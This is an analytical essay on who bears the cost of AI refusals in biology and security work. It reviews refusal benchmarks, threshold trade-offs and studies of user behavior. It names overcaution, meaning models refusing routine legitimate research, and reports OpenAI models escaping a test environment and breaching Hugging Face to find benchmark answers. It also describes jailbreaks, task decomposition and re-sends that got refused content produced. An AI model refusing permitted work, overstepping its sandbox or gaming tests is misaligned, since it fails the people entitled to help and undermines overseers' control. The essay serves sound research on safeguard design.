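# Who bears the cost of AI refusals: compliant researchers and determined attackers

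## Refusal thresholds and the argument that tightening them misses attackers

AI companies make their models refuse some biology and cybersecurity requests because an answer might help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. Many of the same requests come from people with good reasons to ask. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a user who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher needs the answer to decide what a vaccine should present to the immune system. Someone who hopes to make a virus harder for the body to detect could ask for it in the same words.

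Requests of this sort are dual-use, meaning the answer can serve legitimate work or harm. If a researcher and an attacker send the same request, a system that sees only the text must answer both or refuse both, and it gets one of them wrong. Closer reading does not help, because the difference lies in who is asking and what they will do next. Asking for a reason helps only a little, because an attacker can give the same explanation as a researcher, and Wybitul considers such context easy to fabricate. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) distrust stated purposes for the same reason. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, they propose judging cybersecurity requests by their technical content instead.

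Legitimate researchers and attackers also do some of the same work. Security professionals break into systems with the owner's permission, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in July 2026 that their work differs from an attack in its context, meaning who is doing it and under what authorization. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples from biology: makers of live vaccines must grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and scientists developed captopril, a blood-pressure drug, by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

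A developer is therefore effectively deciding how to treat everyone who might send a given text, rather than one person. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, the company asks the model to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to pick the reply that works best across all of them. For most messages, the few bad actors among them gain little, and a full answer is right. For some tasks, the possible harm is so great that Anthropic wants the model to refuse even if only one sender in a million could use the help to do damage. The company also tells the model never to assume that an unhelpful reply is automatically safe.

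### Trained refusals and safety classifiers

A refusal is any response in which an AI system declines a request, whether the decision comes from the model itself or from a filter around it. Developers usually use both.

In refusal training, developers show a model examples of good answers and good refusals, then reward it for the responses that graders prefer, until it declines certain requests on its own. For years they drew the line by the user's apparent intent. OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the weakness of this approach. The company's o3 model answered a technical question in one wording and refused it in a slightly more suspicious one, although both asked for the same information. OpenAI's later method, safe-completion, grades the answer instead of the request. During training, each answer gets a helpfulness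 score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *h* × *s*. A clearly dangerous answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, while a safe general overview can get a high one. The model therefore tends to answer dual-use questions with an overview that leaves out the operational detail, which may be enough for a student but not for a specialist who needs that detail.

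A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes classifiers that score the probability that content is harmful. The system blocks whatever scores above a fixed number, called the refusal threshold. Tightening the threshold means lowering it, so that the system refuses more requests. Refusals that a model learns in training have no single number to adjust, so a developer who wants a stricter model has to change the training and run it again.

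*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how such a filter works at Anthropic. The classifier reads the prompt, then keeps scoring the response as the model generates it, taking the prompt into account. To save computing power, a lightweight classifier can check all traffic and pass about a tenth of it to a more accurate one, which makes the final decision. When a classifier flags an exchange, the user may see an outright refusal, though some systems instead pass the request to a less capable model.

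Someone still has to choose the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. This fixes the burden on ordinary users first and leaves the amount of protection to be measured afterwards. The rate is also an average across all conversations. If 1% of conversations concerned the guarded field and all the refusals fell there, an overall rate of 0.1% would mean a rate of 10% for people who work in that field.

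### What moving the threshold does

Suppose a biology classifier gives each of 10,000 legitimate requests and 100 harmful ones a score between 0 and 1. The counts below are invented.

| Refuse above a score of | Legitimate requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Extra legitimate refusals per extra harmful request refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | – |
| 0.7 | 200 | 25 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 700 | 15 | 50 |
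| 0.3 | 2,000 | 10 | 260 |

Legitimate requests that the system refuses are over-refusals, or false positives. Lowering the threshold keeps every already refused request refused, so it can never reduce over-refusals or increase the number of harmful requests answered. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a test of one filter with such a threshold, reports that the size of this trade-off depends strongly on the set of requests the filter receives.

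The table shows that the number of legitimate requests refused for each additional harmful one rises steeply as the threshold tightens. The system refuses the obviously harmful requests first, and those that remain look more and more like ordinary research. At the strictest setting it has refused about 22 legitimate requests for each harmful one, but that average hides the effect of the last step, which refused 260 for each additional harmful one. Some developers deliberately block a band of probably harmless requests so that they miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band the safety margin. A classifier that distinguishes harmful from legitimate requests more accurately can reduce both wrongful refusals and missed harmful requests, which moving the threshold cannot do.

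The table does not show which row is right. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a benchmark of how AI systems handle biological risk, describes the acceptable level of dual-use risk as a sliding scale set by human values and governance norms, and reports that providers have reached no consensus on it.

The table also counts requests, and a refused request is not yet a prevented harm. The person who sent it may try again.

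### The argument in numbered premises

Brian Williamson, a technology-policy consultant and critic of strict safeguards, wrote in August 2026 in the online journal of CEPA, a policy research centre, that restrictions are unlikely to stop determined hackers from getting comparable capabilities. He argued that restrictions would at best delay the hackers and at worst leave defenders at a disadvantage.

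A full version of the argument needs two characters. A compliant researcher is a legitimate user who respects the provider's rules and does not try to defeat its safeguards. A determined attacker is a person or group with harmful aims who keeps trying after a refusal and will spend time or money on it. Then:

1. Tightening the threshold refuses more legitimate work.
2. Compliant researchers mostly give up after a refusal.
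3. Determined attackers get equivalent help anyway.
4. Determined attackers account for most of the harm.
5. Therefore tightening costs much and protects little.

The direction of premise 1 is hardly in dispute, since it follows from how a threshold works, but the size of the effect is an open question. Measuring it requires running the same system at two settings on requests from the affected field and having experts judge which of the refused requests were legitimate. A single refusal rate, however high, does not show how many more legitimate requests a tighter threshold would refuse.

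Premise 2 is about what happens after a refusal. A researcher might lose a minute rephrasing the question to get an answer, lose a little more time taking it to another model, or drop the experiment and lose the work. Refusal counts don't distinguish between these outcomes, so testing the premise requires logs or interviews that show what users did next.

Premise 3 covers three ways an attacker can get around a refusal. The first is a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked; a universal jailbreak works across many requests. The second is decomposition, which means splitting the harmful task into questions that each look harmless. The third is substitution, which means getting the help from another model or tool. The argument depends on the bypass rate, the share of refused attackers who still obtain equivalent help by any of these routes.

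A demonstration that somebody once broke a safeguard is weak evidence about that rate. The tester may be more skilled than most attackers, and, as Anthropic points out, some jailbreaks reach only into the safety margin, where the unlocked answers were probably harmless to begin with. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out what better evidence would look like:

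- A red team, people paid to get past the safeguards, works through a set of harmful requests. The developer records the hours each member spends and grades every answer from 0, no help at all, to 1, as helpful as the same model without safeguards.
- The developer compares those hours with the time that real attackers would be willing to spend.
- It then estimates the risk with the model deployed and the risk if it had never been released.

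The last comparison involves uplift, which is how much better someone performs with an AI model than with the other resources available to them. When uplift is small, a refusal does little to hinder an attacker. Estimates of uplift also go out of date. Anthropic proposes to score jailbreaks by what they add to the tools attackers already have, and its July 2026 post illustrates this with Log4Shell, a well-known software flaw. Help finding that flaw would have been serious in December 2021, but it adds nothing now that every scanner detects the flaw.

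Premise 4 depends on who does the damage. Linder and colleagues describe cybersecurity roughly as the critics do, with the benefit of answering spread over many legitimate users and the risk often concentrated in a small number of highly capable actors. Researchers can check that description against incident records. There are far fewer large-scale biological attacks to count, so estimates rely on expert judgment. Biological safeguards may also be meant to stop a different kind of person. Clymer and colleagues' safety case is about novices, people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

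The argument is weak here because determined attackers are not necessarily skilled. A well-resourced group can probably find equivalent help somewhere, but a determined novice may try for weeks and fail. If premise 3 is true only of skilled attackers, while premise 4 covers "most of the harm" only if novices are included, the conclusion does not follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws a similar distinction for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Safeguards on such models are much easier to remove, but many users lack the skill or incentive to do it, and the worry is about highly motivated malicious actors.

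Even if both premises describe the same people, refusals can still prevent some harm, because "most" does not mean "all". Suppose determined attackers would cause 90% of the harm, each doing equal damage, and 80% of them get equivalent help after a refusal. Refusals would then prevent a fifth of that 90%, or 18% of the total, plus any harm from casual attackers who give up. Whether 18% is "little" depends on how large the total is.

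### Unequal burden, uselessness and negative marginal value

Complaints about refusals often run together three claims that need different evidence:

- **Unequal burden.** Refusals cost compliant researchers more than they cost attackers.
- **Uselessness.** Refusals prevent no harm, or almost none.
- **Negative marginal value.** Tightening further, from wherever the threshold now stands, does more harm than it prevents.

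The invented counts in the table are enough to distinguish them. Suppose nine in ten refused researchers abandon the work, and eight in ten refused attackers get equivalent help elsewhere. Suppose too that every request comes from a different person and that these rates hold at every threshold. Refusals then burden researchers much more than attackers.

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 makes the system refuse 25 more harmful requests, and five of the people who sent them end up without help. It also refuses 150 more legitimate requests, and 135 of those end in abandoned work, or 27 for each attacker stopped. A reasonable person could accept that tradeoff for questions about dangerous pathogens, but probably not for routine checks of a company's own code. Far fewer people would defend lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, which stops one more attacker and ends 1,170 pieces of legitimate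 work.

The burden is equally lopsided at both steps, and refusals stop somebody at both. Yet the first step may be worth taking even if the last one is not. An unequal burden therefore doesn't show that refusals are useless, or that tightening them further does more harm than good. To show the latter, a critic has to weigh the harm that the extra refusals prevent against the research they block, at the threshold in question.

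If refusals are useless, adding more of them has negative marginal value, as long as refusals do some harm. But negative marginal value doesn't imply that refusals are useless, because a threshold can be too strict at the margin even when the first refusals did a great deal of good. The remedy in that case is to loosen the threshold slightly and keep the remaining refusals.

A safeguard can still be worthwhile even if capable people can remove it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) presents a mathematical model of open-weight releases that includes a case where sophisticated users can strip out the safeguards entirely. Even then, the safeguards are a net benefit if the opportunistic misuse they deter, plus any reduction in irreversible harm, outweighs the friction they impose on defenders and the other benefits lost. With different values, they are a net harm. Williamson's wording is consistent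 with this. A delay is useful to a defender who spends the time repairing the flaw, but worth very little if the same refusals keep the defender from finding it.

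## How often legitimate biologists and security defenders are refused

The first premise leaves open how much legitimate work safeguards refuse. Developers often report that each new generation of models refuses fewer harmless requests, but *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to biology prompts, points out that no shared evidence supports these claims for scientific tasks. Four other groups published measurements that year, two in biology and two in cybersecurity, and found refusal rates for legitimate requests ranging from almost zero to nearly three quarters. Much of that spread comes from differences in which models they tested and which requests they counted as legitimate.

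### Routine biology and concealed hazards

For *BioSecBench-Refusal*, 14 subject-matter experts wrote 61 routine tasks drawn from published research and 46 fictional red-team tasks that conceal a hazard in attached data. In one routine task, the user supplies the structure of a cobra toxin and asks for small proteins that would bind to it, as someone developing an antivenom might. One red-team task asks for help producing an unnamed protein, and the model would have to analyze the sequence to discover that it is a toxin.

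The testers ran every task three times on 16 configurations, each pairing a model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI with software that lets it open files and use tools. The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the tasks with a concealed hazard. Anthropic's Opus models refused the most on both sets. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than tasks with a concealed hazard, and the gap grew as the work's biosafety level (the degree of containment it requires) rose from 1 to 3.

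In most configurations, the provider's filters caused the majority of refusals, blocking requests before the model had reasoned about them. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, filters stopped 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself declined 4%. The model might have declined more without the filters, since the requests they blocked never reached it.

A high refusal rate on legitimate work could simply mean that a provider is strict with everybody, which may be justified if the same strictness catches dangerous requests. Critics object to who gets refused, and the most direct way to test their complaint is to give the same system legitimate and dangerous requests and compare the refusal rates. If the rates are equal, the system is no better at picking out dangerous requests than refusing at random. For example, if one request in 1,000 conceals a hazard and the system refuses 40% of each kind, one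 in 1,000 of the refused requests will also conceal a hazard. A system that refuses legitimate requests more often than dangerous ones does worse than random refusal.

The experts deliberately filled the routine tasks with terms such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion", and kept obvious warning words out of the red-team tasks. Any filter that relies on a prompt's wording will therefore struggle to tell the harmless requests from the dangerous ones. This is a fair test of the critics' argument, because a determined attacker would also hide the purpose of a request. But it doesn't measure how filters perform on ordinary traffic, and it leaves out people who ask openly for something dangerous.

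LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* uses the routine tasks to gauge strictness and doesn't treat every refusal of them as a mistake. It notes that a provider who refuses them is applying a stricter standard than the peer-reviewed journals that published the work. Patrick Boyle of the company American Wetware, one of the paper's authors, is less neutral. He describes his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering in May 2026 as "one of frustration".

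### Questions next to dangerous knowledge

Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, got a much milder result. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) gave 542 expert-written prompts to 52 models from ten developers. They consider 144 of the prompts harmless enough that a model should always answer them, and most of the models answered more than 98% of these. Five models from OpenAI, Moonshot and xAI answered 95% to 98%, and only Anthropic's models were below 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, and several other Claude models answered between 86% and 90%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes over-refusal as a failure of a minority of models for now.

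The prompts that the two strictest models wrongly refused clustered in what Marshall and colleagues call close-to-boundary themes, which cover general or widely known information about risky subjects such as virology and bioweapons. Ten of the 24 harmless themes are of this kind. Practically any model will tell a student how gene editing works. Refusals affect people whose questions are close to dangerous knowledge, which is a much smaller group. But vaccine developers, virologists and biosecurity researchers ask such questions as part of their jobs, so the low average rate probably understates how often they are refused.

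Part of the difference between the two benchmarks comes from format, because *BioSecBench-Refusal* uses multi-step tasks with data files and BioTIER uses single questions. The definition of legitimate work probably matters more. Besides the 144 harmless prompts, BioTIER has 249 about the most dangerous knowledge and 149 about dual-use research, such as general methods of virus engineering and ways to measure how much of a pathogen a sample contains. Marshall and colleagues want models to refuse the dual-use prompts to the general public and answer them for verified researchers. They tested the models with ordinary user access, so they scored refusals of dual-use prompts as correct. A virologist without special access would consider the same refusals over-refusals.

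Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the 398 dangerous and dual-use prompts, so it let about 14 through. Even if all 14 were dual-use, it refused at least nine in ten of the dual-use prompts. If legitimate researchers had sent all the dual-use prompts along with the harmless ones, the share of legitimate requests that Sonnet 4.6 refused would rise from 24% to at least 57%, well inside the range that *BioSecBench-Refusal* reports for routine work. The two studies disagree less about how the models behave than about whether the public should get answers to dual-use questions.

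### Student defenders under attack

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines how three AI models responded to 2,390 prompts from the competition. Everyone who wrote the prompts was doing authorized defensive work, so any refusal was an over-refusal.

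The models refused 12.2% of the prompts, or 291. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%. The rates also differed greatly by task:

| Defensive task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing off weak points in a configuration) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
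| Log analysis | 0% |

Refusals of malware analysis are unsurprising, since an analyst has to discuss how malicious software works. Hardening is an odd task to find at the top, because it means making a system harder to break into. Campbell and colleagues offer no explanation specific to it. They sorted prompts into tasks by searching for words such as "harden" and "lock down", but they do not report in the text how many prompts matched. The 43.8% refusal rate could therefore mean 7 refusals out of 16 prompts or 70 out of 160.

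They also detected refusals by pattern matching, looking for phrases such as "I'm unable to" and warnings about misuse. When three authors labeled 200 responses by hand, the automatic labels agreed with their majority label 80% of the time but marked 50% of the responses as refusals, compared with 35% by hand. The paper therefore treats its rates as upper bounds. We can't simply scale them down by the same ratio, because the method flagged only 12.2% of the full set, so the sample was evidently not typical.

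The study would bear more directly on the critics' argument if it showed that refusals hurt the students' defense. Campbell and colleagues say in their methods section that they correlated teams' refusal rates with their competition scores, but they report no correlation in the results or appendix, so the effect on the teams is unknown. A student who was refused may have lost the machine, or may have reworded the question and continued.

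The paper also concludes that the burden is asymmetric because attackers face no such constraints, and *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) repeats the claim. But the study measured only how often defenders were refused. It had no data on attackers and assumed that they would jailbreak a model or use one without safeguards. This assumption is the third premise of the argument and needs separate evidence.

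### Current models on security work

All three models in the competition study date from 2024. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models on 430 tasks built around known software flaws and hacking challenges. Each task has three separate phases. In the first, the model looks for a flaw in some code and explains it. In the second, it writes a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the flaw is real, for instance by making the program crash. In the third, it writes an exploit that uses the flaw to gain access or steal data.

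Saebo and colleagues count all analysis requests as safe and all exploit requests as risky. Some proofs of concept are harmless and others are nearly finished attacks, so three security experts rated each one from 1 to 4, with higher ratings for those needing less work to become a usable weapon. Those rated 1 or 2 count as safe. This gives 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

Five of the seven closed models (those whose developers keep the parameters private) refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models hardly ever refused anything.

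The range for the closed models covers two rather different policies. All five refused every request for a proof of concept, including the 157 that the experts had rated as low-risk, which alone gives a 27% refusal rate on safe requests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused almost nothing else, turning down only five of the 430 requests to find and explain a flaw. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, the strictest of the five, answered 37.6% of the safe requests, which means it refused nearly half of those 430 requests. A provider could defend refusing all proofs of concept, especially as pairs of experts disagreed about whether a request was safe or risky about 18% of the time. Refusing half of the requests to find a bug is harder to defend if defenders are supposed to use these models.

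When a filter passed a request from Opus 5.5 to the less capable Opus 5, Saebo and colleagues stopped the test and counted the fallback as a refusal. All but five of Opus 5.5's refusals were fallbacks. An ordinary user would often have received an answer from the weaker model, but the study did not measure how useful that answer would have been.

Two closed models answered some risky requests, and neither distinguished well between low-risk and high-risk proofs of concept. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the low-risk requests and 13% of the high-risk ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused the low-risk requests more often than the high-risk ones, at 93% and 76%.

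A late refusal can also waste work that an early one would have avoided. Opus 4.8 processed about 247,000 tokens (fragments of text) on average before refusing, while GPT-6 Astra's filter stopped the request immediately in 863 of 865 cases.

### Refusals triggered by wording

Every prompt in Campbell and colleagues' data came from a defender, so differences in purpose cannot explain why the models answered some prompts and refused others. The models refused prompts that contained a term such as "exploit" or "payload" 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest.

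The models seem to refuse requests that resemble harmful ones in overall content, not just those that contain forbidden words. Campbell and colleagues trained simple programs to predict the refusals and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A program that used only the presence of attack terms or a claim of authorization scored 0.57, while one that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.83. Refusing based on overall resemblance is a more sophisticated mistake than reacting to a single word, but it leaves the defender no better off, because a request to explain how an intruder keeps access to a machine will resemble a request for help keeping it.

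Provider-side filters now make most of the refusals. In CyberDualEval, filters and fallbacks accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. In biology, *BioSecBench-Refusal* found that configurations which refused more routine tasks also refused more concealed hazards, with a correlation of 0.91. It interprets this as a sign that the surface text triggers both kinds of refusal. The correlation alone is weak evidence for that, because if some providers are simply stricter than others, they will refuse more of both, whatever their filters respond to. The higher refusal rates on routine work are better evidence, since a filter that detected the actual hazards would refuse the hazardous tasks more often.

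Explaining the purpose of a request does not seem to prevent refusals. In the competition data, models refused 21.8% of prompts with a sign of authorization, such as "I'm on the blue team", compared with 11.6% of those without one. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to associate such statements with jailbreaks, because attackers make the same claims. When they rewrote refused prompts to remove the sign of authorization, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

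The effect may be real, but the samples are small. The published percentages imply that only about 130 prompts contained a sign of authorization, so the 21.8% is based on roughly 30 refusals. The highest rate in the paper, 50% for prompts with both an attack term and a sign of authorization, seems to come from about ten prompts. The list of signs was also broad enough to include "our network" and "competition". For the rewriting test, the paper describes no control that resent the refused prompts unchanged. Models do not always give the same answer twice, so some of those refusals might have disappeared without the rewriting.

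Newer models vary in how they react when users explain who they are. Saebo and colleagues tested five models on 50 of their tasks with an added sentence in which the user claimed to be a student with a lab assignment, a member of a security team, a hired penetration tester or someone running a benchmark. Three of the models barely reacted. Opus 5.5 answered 53.4% of safe requests without an explanation, 37.0% when the user claimed to be a student, and at most 50.7% with the other claims. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky requests when given an explanation.

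A model can reasonably ignore a user's claim to be authorized, since anyone can type one. That is why some programs verify authorization outside the chat. Providers should not want a model to become stricter after such a claim, because that penalizes researchers who volunteer one, while attackers can leave it out. They should not want it to become more lenient either, because anyone willing to lie would benefit.

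*BioSecBench-Refusal* suggests another remedy, having the model reason about the biology instead of filtering the words. The testers tried this by asking the models to judge whether someone should accept each task. GPT-5.5 and Grok then caught between 14.5% and 19.6% of the concealed hazards, up from 13%, but GPT-5.5's own refusals of routine tasks also rose, from 4% to 20% in one configuration. These figures suggest that asking for a judgment made the model more likely to refuse in general and only slightly better at finding hazards, although the filters blocked so many requests first that there were few real judgments to count. LatchBio later ran the benchmark on Grok 4.6, which got the best combined score so far for refusing disguised hazards and completing routine work, a significant improvement on versions tested earlier.

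### What stricter settings have cost

Most of these figures describe a system at one setting, and providers rarely publish what happens when they tighten it. BioTIER includes an unplanned comparison that comes close to showing this. Marshall and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in May 2026 and again on July 2 with the same prompts and grading. Between the tests, its refusal rate on the dangerous and dual-use prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the July refusals came from a provider-side filter that had not fired in May. The share of harmless prompts that the model answered changed by no more than about two percentage points.

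Loosening refusals had just as little effect on the harmless prompts. Over the same weeks, GPT-5.5 became 15 points less likely to refuse the dangerous and dual-use prompts, and xAI's Grok 4.20 12 points less likely, yet both answered about as many harmless prompts as before. This is good evidence that increases in safety don't always burden honest users to a similar degree. However, Gemini's additional refusals were spread across both the dangerous and the dual-use themes, so some of them would have affected researchers working in those fields.

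Comparing models suggests that, near the strict end, each further gain in refusing dangerous prompts also means refusing more harmless ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 refused about 73% of BioTIER's dangerous and dual-use prompts and answered around 98% or more of the harmless ones. The strictest Claude models refused over 90% of the dangerous and dual-use prompts and answered between 76% and 89% of the harmless ones. One would expect this pattern from tightening a refusal threshold, but the models come from different companies, and their classifiers may differ in accuracy as well as strictness.

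In CyberDualEval, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 21.6% of the risky tasks whose results Saebo and colleagues could check, while the later Opus 5.5 refused them all. The share of safe requests answered also fell, from over 55% to 37.6%. At OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol and the later GPT-6 Astra both refused every risky request, but the share of safe requests answered rose from 55.5% to 72.4%. The models in each pair differ in more than their refusal threshold, so neither comparison isolates the threshold's effect. Still, OpenAI's results show that a provider can keep refusing every risky request while refusing far fewer safe ones.

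### The CDC and Hugging Face cases

People often cite two incidents from 2026 as examples of safeguards hindering those who protect the public. Details of the biology incident are scarce. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, mentions in one sentence that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The researchers were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak.

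Neither the CDC nor Anthropic appears to have published an account of what happened, so it is unclear what the researchers asked, how many requests failed or whether the refusals delayed any part of the response. Ordinary users complained about something similar. *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, a technology forum post by the user pell, quotes a notice that offered to continue the chat with an older model, Sonnet 4. If the CDC researchers saw the same notice, they could have gotten some answer from the older model, but nobody has reported whether they did.

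In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried using commercial AI models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

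The disclosure did not name the models that had refused. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), a later technical report from the company identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which staff had tried and which "refused a large part of that work".

This was a clear over-refusal, and it came at a very bad time. Hugging Face had to work around it, though the disclosure doesn't specify how long that took. A company without the staff or hardware to run a large model itself might have had to do the analysis by hand.

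The case is weaker evidence about attackers. Hugging Face wrote that no usage policy had constrained the attacker, but acknowledged that it did not know which model was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. They had escaped from a restricted test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for answers to a security benchmark. No person with harmful aims had met a refusal and found a way around it, so the incident cannot show whether stricter safeguards would have stopped such a person. Hugging Face wrote that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. It advised other defenders to choose a capable model that they can run themselves, and to have it vetted and ready before an incident.

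## What users do after a refusal

When commercial models refused Hugging Face's requests, its staff switched to another model and finished the job. The second premise of the critics' argument is that compliant researchers mostly give up rather than switch. Testing this requires estimating what users who were refused would have done if they had gotten an answer. Counting those who stop replying after a refusal isn't enough, because many people leave a chatbot after a single reply, however good it was.

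A company could get that estimate by refusing some users at random, but it would have to answer risky prompts it normally refuses. Researchers outside the company could not run the experiment.

### A natural experiment in chat logs

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used old chat logs as a substitute for a randomized experiment. Chatbots generate their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. One request, for a cartoon episode in which a girl hypnotizes her cousin, appears word for word in ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which refused it nine times and answered it once. If chance alone decided which users were refused, any average difference between what they and the other users did next is an effect of the refusal.

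Kireyev applied this idea to 354,127 English conversations with 15 models, from WildChat and a similar public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. The method has four steps:

1. Keep the conversations whose first prompt scored above a low cutoff on a content-moderation tool, since refusals are concentrated there.
2. Have an AI judge label the model's first reply as a refusal or not.
3. Record whether the user sent another message.
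4. Estimate from similar prompts that the model answered how likely each refused user was to continue after an answer, and compare this with what the user did.

In the cartoon example, one user sent no more messages after being refused. Kireyev's statistical model estimated a 29% chance that this user would have continued after an answer, so the conversation counts toward a negative effect of refusal on continuing. The published figure for GPT-4 Turbo is the average of 36,410 such comparisons.

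Users of Koala-13b, an early open chatbot, were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message after a refusal than after an answer. When Kireyev compared similar prompts, the gap shrank to 3 points. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model replies, so the unadjusted gap overstates the effect of refusals.

The method still assumes that no hidden factor both caused the refusal and made the user leave. For six of the 13 groups that Kireyev could measure precisely, such a factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result. A weaker factor could overturn the results for the other groups.

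### How many refused users continued

Each of the 13 groups consists of one model's conversations from one pool of users. In seven groups, a refusal cut the chance that the user would send another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was 17.4 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and the drops for two later versions were 13.4 and 9.8. The drop also depended on the users. For the same version of GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points on ordinary traffic and 2.9 on a sample chosen for its riskier prompts.

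The 17-point drop is large in relative terms because few users would have continued anyway. Kireyev's error bounds imply that about 34% of the people whom the original GPT-4 refused would have written again after an answer, and about 17% did so after the refusal, so the refusal cut the rate by about half. In the seven groups with a clear effect, the relative drop ranged from 24% to 51%.

Across the 13 groups, the models refused at the start of about 22,200 conversations, and the user sent another message in only 3,046 of them, or 14%. But Kireyev counts a user who tries again in a new conversation as having left, and this may have happened often. In the three largest groups of risky WildChat prompts, 77% to 84% of the matched pairs of near-identical prompts came from the same internet address, so many people were submitting much the same prompt more than once.

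GPT-3.5 was the only model whose users seemed noticeably more likely to write again after a refusal, by 8.2 points. The uncertainty range runs from a drop of 5.9 points to a rise of 22.2, so the true effect could be zero. Kireyev attributes the estimate to a set of persistent users rather than to the model. Of the follow-ups in this group that contained any text, 61% repeated or rephrased the refused request and 17% attempted a jailbreak. Of all follow-ups in the group, 41% were re-sends with no new text. In a spot check, the model frequently produced the refused content after a re-send.

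The 78% figure is the same across all 13 groups, so GPT-3.5's users were not unusual in this respect. It is also weak evidence of defiance, since people normally refine what they asked for, and 89% of follow-ups to an answered prompt continued with the same request or escalated it. Hostile replies were more common after a refusal than after an answer. Jailbreak attempts made up 20% of follow-ups versus 7%, and complaints made up 8% versus 1%.

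The figure also describes only the users who stayed. Counting re-sends, users pressed the refused request again in about 11% of all refused conversations. Most people drop the request and a small minority keeps pushing, as critics describe, but the study can't show that those who stopped were researchers and those who persisted were attackers, because nobody knows who they were. The prompts that Kireyev quotes are mostly for role-play, insults and violent fiction, and someone who retries one of those could as easily be a novelist as a criminal.

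The models date from 2023 to 2025, and both platforms attracted enthusiasts and testers, who lose little by leaving. A virologist with a grant deadline has more reason to persist and knows better how to rephrase the question.

Users who send another message after a refusal do not necessarily get help. In *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026), college students submitted their ChatGPT conversations and noted whether they had achieved what they wanted. Conversations with several exchanges failed 2.5 times as often as those with one. These failures had many causes besides refusals, but they suggest that users who keep typing are often having difficulty.

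### What researchers report

Most other research on reactions to refusals measures feelings. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate correct answers, false answers and refusals. Participants liked refusals least, below false answers that they recognized as less accurate. Explanations made refusals more acceptable when they were rare, but not when they were frequent. These refusals cited a lack of information, so people may react differently to refusals on safety grounds. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that the reason a model gives may affect whether users rephrase, change course or lose trust, but they analyzed the wording of refusals from 16 models and did not test this on users.

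*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying what people do after a refusal, using 53 survey responses and 16 interviews. It covers mental health support, where a refused user may be in distress and wants something quite different from a laboratory protocol.

No published study appears to have tracked what working scientists do after a refusal, so the evidence is limited to personal accounts. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), based on interviews with experts, reports that safeguards often restrict well-intentioned use of coding agents in biology, but it doesn't cover how researchers responded.

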